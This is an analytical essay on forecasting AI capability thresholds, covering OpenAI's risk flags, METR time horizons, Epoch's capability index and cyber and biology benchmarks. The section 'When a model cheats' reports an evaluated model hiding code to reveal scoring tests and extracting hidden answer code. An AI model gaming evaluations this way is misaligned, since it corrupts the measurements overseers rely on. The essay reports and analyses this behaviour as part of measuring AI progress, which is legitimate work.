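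OpenAI had test results to inform its cyber forecast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach High. Someone who saw those two scores had good reason to expect a cyber flag soon, which they could not have inferred from the date of the biology flag alone.

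OpenAI's cyber forecast is limited evidence of foresight for two reasons. "The near future" has no end date, so only a very long wait could have proved the forecast wrong. OpenAI also decides when to launch its models and how to rate them, and a company already planning for a High model will probably find it easier to rate one High as a precaution. In the passages where it forecast High cyber capability, OpenAI made no such forecast for self-improvement and only rated the models below High. This record therefore does not directly test how well OpenAI can foresee the self-improvement threshold, which is the one equal-gap extrapolation was used to predict.

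### Months rather than years

A defender of equal-gap extrapolation can give up on exact dates and argue that the gap from biology to cyber was still useful in February 2026, because it suggested that the wait for self-improvement would be months rather than years. That was right, as the wait was 285 days. The three other completed lags between successive flags at the same OpenAI tier were 25, 141 and 203 days. A safety team that used the 203-day gap as a rough guide and prepared for High self-improvement during 2026 would have been ready in time.

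This is the best case for the method, and it needs much weaker assumptions. The distance to the next threshold only has to be roughly the same size as the last one. If r could be anything from a third to three, the February forecast would have been a flag between April 2026 and October 2027, which is a sensible forecast and was correct.

The lag may not have contributed much to the prediction. In April 2025, o3 was below High in all three categories, and ten months later OpenAI had flagged two of them. Anyone who saw how quickly models were improving might have expected the third within a year or two without calculating the lag. The lag makes that expectation more concrete, but it mostly reflects the same rapid progress.

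Completed lags also make waits look shorter than they are, because a threshold is counted only once a model reaches it, and the longest waits are missing until they end. By 17 November 2026, 77 days had passed since OpenAI's firm Critical flag in cyber, and it had not issued one in biology or self-improvement. If either takes three years, a forecaster who averages only the completed lags will have been far too confident that it would come soon.

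Equal-gap extrapolation from the November flag adds another 285 days and gives 29 August 2027. But OpenAI has now flagged all three of its High categories, so there is no High threshold left for that date to predict. A forecaster could apply the date to Critical biology or Critical self-improvement, but would need other grounds for choosing between them and would be using a gap between High flags to predict a Critical one.

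## Task length as a clock

The time between OpenAI's flags depends on both the distance between thresholds and the speed of progress. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs a separate measure of speed, such as METR's time horizons.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks that drew on research and software engineering skills. Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 update, has 228. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier. Tasks come with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

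People attempt the tasks first. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, puts the usual number of attempts at about four per task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one slow worker. For example, the geometric mean of two and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

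AI models then attempt the same tasks, using software that lets them run tools over many steps. Each model makes six independent attempts at every task, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating before finalizing the scores.

METR next fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success, p, to the time the task takes a person, h:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(h)

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α ÷ β. With h measured in minutes, a hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes.

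Finally, METR plots each model's horizon, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in the steady growth.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily work unattended for eight hours. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the model's chances on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee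 who already knew the code would be faster.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR's first headline result was that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR published all but the last row of this table when it released Time Horizon 1.1. The last row is for its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives that update's doubling time as 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

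| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | – |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | – |
| Latest update | Expanded in November 2026 | About 110 days | – |

Some of this shortening comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because it changed the task suite. The new tasks lowered its task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

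The acceleration also appears with the original tasks alone, where the doubling time falls from 196 days over the whole period to 109 days since 2024. If growth is still speeding up, any forecast with a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with the time it took people. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so the recent trend includes this easy stretch, which might explain the fast doubling times.

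That suspicion seems to be wrong. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes, already beyond the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 295 days later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Between those two models the horizon doubled every 115 days, faster than the 131-day trend. Comparing two models with wide error margins doesn't prove much, but there is no sign here of a slowdown on harder tasks.

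### From a task length to a date

The time for the horizon to grow from H₀ to H* is t = T × log₂(H* ÷ H₀), where T is the doubling time, H₀ is the current horizon and H* is the horizon at which a model would reach the threshold.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient starting point because it came out on 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI raised its High cyber flag. METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then in early March corrected an error in its curve fitting. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives the horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

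The next table uses two targets, a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, task length must double 3.8 times to reach a work-month and 7.4 times to reach a work-year. A doubling time of 212 days corresponds to METR's original estimate of seven months.

| Target | T = 110 days | T = 131 days | T = 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
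| Work-year | April 2028 | September 2028 | May 2030 |

To get the June 2027 date, multiply 3.8 by 131, which gives 498 days, and count forward from 5 February 2026.

A twofold error in either task length moves the date by only one doubling time, or about four months at the 131-day rate. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so it shifts the date more for distant targets. Using 212 days instead of 131 delays the predicted date for work-month tasks by ten months and for work-year tasks by 20.

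The wide confidence interval on the starting point is still a serious problem. With a doubling time of 131 days, a model that started at 66 hours would have reached a work-month at the end of July 2026, while one that started at 5.3 hours would get there in November 2027.

### What task length did the self-improvement flag imply?

None of the three developers defines its threshold in hours, so forecasters always have to use their own judgment to set H*. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research, for example, is based on the pace of progress, which doesn't translate into an obvious number of hours. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets the threshold if AI plausibly makes capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

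A forecast made in February 2026 would have depended heavily on the task length chosen to represent High self-improvement. Suppose three forecasters had all accepted a 12-hour time horizon that doubled every 131 days. One who chose an eight-hour workday would have concluded that models had already passed the threshold. One who chose a 40-hour work week would have predicted about 20 September 2026, and one who chose a work-month would have predicted June 2027. The September date falls inside the window in which OpenAI's models actually crossed, so the second forecaster would have looked very skilled, even though nothing in OpenAI's framework supported choosing 40 hours.

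Once a flag has a date, the formula can run backwards to estimate the target:

H* = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ T)

OpenAI flagged GPT-6.2 Astra for self-improvement 285 days after the cyber flag, which is 2.2 doublings at 131 days each. If the trend held, the frontier horizon had reached about 54 hours by then. It would have been 30 hours with a doubling time of 212 days, and about 73 hours with a doubling time of 110 days.

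The same 131-day trend gives 36 hours for day 210, when the earlier GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI rated that model below High, so the threshold would lie between 36 and 54 hours. As a rough check, Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. That is close to the trend's 36 hours, though the November figure comes from an expanded set of tasks and may not be strictly comparable.

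The uncertainty in the 12-hour horizon carries over to the 54-hour target. Starting from 5.3 hours gives a target of 24 hours, and starting from 66 gives almost 300. The 12-hour horizon is also for an Anthropic model, while the flags are OpenAI's. METR's figures describe the frontier as a whole, and OpenAI's best model could be ahead of or behind it at any given time.

Task length should also help show whether the later gap was longer because the thresholds were farther apart or because progress slowed. GPT-5 came out three weeks after OpenAI's biology flag and had a horizon of 214 minutes on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The horizon then doubled every 104 days until it reached 12 hours in February 2026, and every 121 days from there to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week. By this measure, progress slowed a little, and the self-improvement threshold was about 1.2 times as far above the cyber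 threshold as the cyber threshold was above the biology one.

The 12-hour figure is the end of the first period and the start of the second, so any error in it lengthens one distance and shortens the other. The ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.5 if the true horizon was 20 hours and rises to about six if it was 5.3 hours, and both horizons are within the confidence interval. Task length is the right kind of evidence for separating distance from speed, but here it is too imprecise to do so.

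### Where the long tasks run out

The confidence intervals are so wide because METR has few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have times estimated by an expert rather than measured from successful attempts. Estimated times are therefore more common among the long tasks, where forecasts need the best data.

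In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in human completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

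This supports the estimate of T but weakens the estimate of H₀. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for a fixed target by a little over five months. ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they should. That could affect the doubling time, but nobody can test it without more data from METR.

The tasks are also becoming too easy for the models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Because it failed so few of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where its ability ends, which is why the upper limit of its interval is 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice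 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Starting from 12 hours, the 131-day trend passes the 16-hour limit at the end of March 2026. Every target in the tables above exceeds that limit, as does the 54 hours implied by the self-improvement flag. From the spring until METR expanded its tasks in November, forecasters were mostly extrapolating the trend, without reliable measurements to correct it.

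*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) sets out METR's newest position. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. This gives the trend more room to continue. But having several professionals spend weeks on the same task is very expensive, so human times for the longest tasks will probably remain estimates.

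### When a model cheats

In the summer of 2026, cheating became a bigger source of error than the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

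METR's standard practice is to mark such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the run as a failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so a failure could understate its ability. Discarding these runs avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work, though finding a hidden loophole can take considerable skill.

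METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Depending on the scoring decision, the estimate for this model ranges from 11.3 to 270 hours. That is a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, which is longer than the 488 days between OpenAI's first High flag, for biology, and its third, for self-improvement.

The trend from February gives about 27 hours for a model launched in early July, which fits the first two rows of the table equally well. The test therefore could not show whether the trend was continuing. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Those conclusions seem sensible, but METR assessed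 the model partly by assuming the trend, so the model cannot count as evidence for it.

### Reliability and messy work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. METR also reports horizons at 80%, which are much shorter. In its February figures, before the March correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so a forecaster can use the same doubling time with a lower starting point. Starting from 63 minutes and doubling every 131 days, the 80% horizon would reach a work-month in September 2028, 15 months after the 50% horizon does. The 50% horizon would reach a work-year that same month.

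Neither success rate is clearly the right one for a threshold. A research assistant that fails half the time can still be very useful if someone can check its results quickly and run it again. Even 80% would be far too low for an agent that runs a business by itself, because a single bad mistake may be permanent. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

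Benchmark tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, while real projects depend on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten standards. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The horizon also varies greatly between fields, even where it grows at a similar rate.

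Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the horizons expected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At 131 days per doubling, those ratios amount to 22 and 23 months of progress. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index of many tests, not from METR's measurements, so the conversion may explain some of the gap, though the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

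Other tests on real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. One of the six was the model that OpenAI had just rated High in self-improvement. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, one of which was to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful.

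A fixed gap between benchmarks and real work would do little harm to the formula. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of METR's, a target calculated from an earlier flag, such as the 54 hours, would already account for the gap. But the gap may be growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, a doubling time from benchmarks will give dates that are too early for any threshold that depends on real work.

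### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted how long the frontier horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model measured by then was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the faster recent growth was real, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

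By 5 March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To get from 12 hours in early February to 100 by 31 December, the horizon would have to double about every 108 days, close to the 110-day doubling time in METR's latest update.

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September, models reached the 80th percentile of the January forecast almost four months before the end of the year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December. The March forecast may therefore be slightly high, but it is much closer than the January one. The main mistake in January was giving too much weight to the slow growth before 2024. Using a doubling time of 212 days in 2026 would have been the same mistake.

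Cotra also doubts that the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks of work, because few very long tasks have to be done as a single piece. Fixing a bug for an hour requires keeping the whole problem in mind, so splitting the job among several people wouldn't help. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes several years of work almost always consists of smaller parts that different people can do at the same time.

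An extreme version of this argument is that once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, and others would carry out the parts and keep good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. A colleague of Cotra's suggests measuring the calendar time a large team needs for a task, which may be a better measure of its difficulty than the hours one person would spend on it.

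If Cotra is even partly right, the work-year dates in the table above are too late for software projects that can easily be divided into smaller tasks. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon takes about 20 months to grow from 80 hours to 2,000, but a well-organized group of agents might be able to do these projects without waiting for most of that time to pass. Work that depends on one long line of thought, like a mathematician's year on a single conjecture, would still need the 2,000-hour horizon.

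## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

METR's task lengths come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A forecaster who uses them to predict when a biology threshold will be reached, or who uses the gap between biology and cyber warnings to predict the date of the self-improvement flag, assumes that abilities in all these domains rise together on one scale. Test scores support this assumption fairly well for ranking models, but much less well for estimating how far apart thresholds are.

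### The evidence for one scale

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

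expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and the benchmark soon becomes too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

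Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number per model can be useful. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

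Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores a few underlying quantities could account for. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The figure is almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also finds up to three components larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the largest component at only about half. Studies find different numbers of factors partly because they test different generations of models, according to the *ADELE technical blog*, but they all find one much larger than the rest.

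This is good evidence that a model better at one thing will usually be better at others. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because few of the benchmarks measure them. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index.

### Progress on everything at once

Scores can also rise together without any shared ability. For example, a developer might have one team collecting biology data and another building hacking exercises. Neither team's work raises scores in the other domain, but the developer trains every new model on the latest work from both. Biology and cyber scores would correlate almost perfectly across the developer's models, but the correlation would end if the developer closed the biology team.

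Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data slightly supports the contingent view. It separates models that are good at computer-based agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced math from models with the opposite profile. Nearly all the models in the first group are Claude models. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and the extra skill did not carry over to advanced math. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same pattern in later models, though the math gap may be narrowing.

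Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of time from scores on twelve benchmarks. The scores were from July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The confidence interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the share might not have fallen at all.

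A large common factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age, which we would not expect under the two-team story unless some developers were better at everything. But adjusting for date is crude, because later models really are more capable, and the adjustment removes some of that progress along with the coincidental correlation.

Zhu also tested how well the other eleven benchmarks predict a model's score on a test of paid professional work or agent tasks. Their simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81%. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors. But Zhu's method learns from other models that have already taken the test in question, and a forecaster waiting for the first model to cross a threshold has no such examples.

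### Correlation leaves the distances open

Even a perfect correlation between abilities in two domains would not determine how far apart in time models cross the two thresholds. Suppose general capability, C, rises by 14 points a year, ability in biology equals C, and ability in cyber equals C − 10. If both thresholds are at 150, models cross the biology threshold when C reaches 150 and the cyber threshold when C reaches 160, about eight and a half months later. If ability in cyber equals C − 30 instead, the correlation is still exactly 1, but the lag is almost 26 months.

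The abilities can also rise at different speeds. If cyber ability gained half a point for every point of C, the correlation would still be 1, but a later pair of thresholds could have a very different lag. Rank correlations contain even less information about distance because they use only the order of the models.

Placing the thresholds on Epoch AI's index doesn't solve the problem. At a steady 14 points a year, OpenAI's 203-day and 285-day gaps at the High tier become 7.8 and 10.9 points. Their ratio is unchanged because both gaps are multiplied by the same rate. A forecaster could instead use the scores of the models that OpenAI flagged, but these are imprecise. The 90% interval for o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is nearly three months of progress.

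A deeper objection is also that equal distances on the index may not be equal increases in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130, because the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which splits the index into four abilities and adds human test-takers, gives an idea of how much this can matter. Four of its ten runs settled on a different fit to the data, which moved the dates at which AI passes various human levels by a few months to years.

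### Growth rates in software and cyber

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, a more natural unit, so they allow a more direct comparison of speeds. Horizons grow at similar rates in fields outside software, but METR expects their lengths to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In an early example from Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, the best systems at the time completed little more than 40% of a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, but could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

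The lag between two domains is most likely to be stable when abilities in both grow at similar rates from different starting points. If the horizon in software is four times that in cyber and both double every five months, cyber will reach any given task length ten months after software. The lag stays at ten months as long as the two rates match.

For cyber, the main series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI measured task length by timing human experts on more than a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, and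 reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two other efforts adapted METR's method. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five benchmarks whose tasks would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts, and The Decoder reported its results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

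| Source | Domain and period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, from METR's data | Software, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| Peters | Cyber, about five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
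| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

AISI's February estimate of the cyber doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which one model is left out. This range only tests the effect of removing single models and isn't a full confidence interval, but it includes the software figure of 4.2 months, so these data don't show that cyber and software abilities grow at different rates. That is consistent with a shared driver, but it would also be expected because both domains consist largely of reading and writing code. It is therefore weak evidence about biology, where the main tests report accuracy or correlation rather than a task length that could be tracked for doubling.

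The estimated time horizons are much less reliable than their growth rates. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at six minutes, and Lyptus Research put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at about three hours. Taken literally, these estimates mean the horizon grew thirtyfold in eight months, doubling every seven weeks, far faster than either study's own trend. Most of the jump must come from differences in method. Peters, in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), lists making only one attempt at each task as a limit of the earlier work.

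Comparisons between domains need the same caution, because METR and Lyptus Research used different tasks and computing budgets. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, four times the Lyptus figure for cyber. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that would put cyber more than 11 months behind software, but nobody knows how much of the fourfold difference would remain if both had used the same tasks and budgets.

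### When one domain jumps

A steady lag also requires that no domain suddenly pulls ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, despite the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-time break or the start of a faster trend, and its longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to measure the limit of the models' abilities.

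Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (one to five months). Seven months is slightly longer than the 203-day lag between OpenAI's High flags for biology and cyber. A forecaster who treated that lag as fixed would have to accept that a single release can be ahead of the cyber trend by as much time.

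It is harder to say whether cyber moved ahead of other domains or the models improved at everything. Epoch AI measured the jump against the cyber trend, and a general improvement would also have produced a jump. In AISI's figures for software, adding Mythos Preview shortens METR's doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, which hints that cyber moved ahead. But METR's tasks were by then too easy to register a very large gain, so a jump in software might not have shown up.

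Cyber also covers several abilities. Epoch AI found a clear advance in writing exploits, which turn a known flaw into an attack, but could not establish a similar advance in finding flaws. Companies reported many more flaws after Mythos Preview came out, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

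Lags between models also depend on the choice of test, even within one domain. AISI compared GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills at the time of testing, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months on short cyber tasks and by seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Comparing two consecutive flagship models from one developer avoids some of these problems. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and outside testers gave both models the same tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers three sets of the company's hacking tests. In the largest, FrontierCyber, models try to break into real software and hardware with no planted flaws. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the models' knowledge of biology and ability to do computer-based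 biology tasks. The table combines these results with some of OpenAI's own.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Cyber | Multi-stage attacks (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Cyber | Reverse engineering, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Cyber | Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Biology | Viral-capsid packaging (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
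| Biology | Practical work on human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Biology | Reproducing published biology AI models | 69% | 83% |

In cyber, the number of FrontierCyber solutions rose by a factor of two and a half and most other scores rose sharply, but Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection. In biology, the capsid and pathogen scores were flat and the score for rare knowledge fell, but Astra was clearly better than Sol at reproducing biology models from published papers. It also did better on OpenAI's protein function test.

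These tests use different scales, so a gain of 52 solutions on one cannot be compared directly with a change of 0.001 on another. Epoch AI's formula gives a rough idea of how much the scale matters. At 14 points a year, general capability rises about two points in 56 days. On a test with a slope of 0.6, two points would raise a score from 15% to 37%, close to the actual rise on FrontierCyber. On a test with one-eighth of that slope, they would raise a score only from 66.5% to about 70%. A shallow slope could therefore obscure most of a real improvement in biology, but it would not make a score fall.

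Even within FrontierCyber, difficulty is hard to order. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did worst on the Easy ones if Elite is excluded. If specialists struggle to rank hacking challenges by how difficult they will be for AI, no one is likely to be able to place a biology threshold and a cyber threshold on one scale in advance.

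### Different speeds or different tests

The contrast may arise because biology and cyber abilities improve from the same cause but at different speeds. It is immediately clear whether a hacking attempt worked, so hacking is well suited to the trial-and-error training used for reasoning models. Predicting which altered virus shell will package successfully depends on laboratory data that a model can't generate. If so, the biology gains should appear where the work is mostly programming, such as reproducing published AI models.

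Astra may instead have improved about as much in biology without the tests showing it. The pathogen test is the most likely to have missed the improvement. In April 2026, SecureBio gave it to GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and beat every human expert who had taken it. Three successive OpenAI models have now scored within two points of each other on it. A test can stop measuring improvement well below 100% if some of its questions are ambiguous or its answer key contains errors.

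Refusals add to the problem. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, while OpenAI counts them as correct. If a model refuses the most dangerous questions, the rest may be easier or harder than average, so models that refuse different questions have in effect taken different tests. In SecureBio's April assessment, the only models to beat GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test were GPT-5.4, which had refused 35% of it, and Claude Opus 4, which had refused over 90%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests.

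The results of the design tests are harder to explain away. Refusals can't account for the result on coronavirus cell entry, because even the version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests barely beat Sol. Both models also scored well below OpenAI's indicative threshold on the capsid test. Noise in the laboratory measurements could limit how high a model can score on that test, but the experts who advised OpenAI on the threshold presumably thought it was attainable.

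Cyber tests have their own distortions, which can understate or overstate ability. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser component, so the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI thinks the score may also be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. FrontierCyber is less prone to both problems because it uses current products and still has many unsolved challenges.

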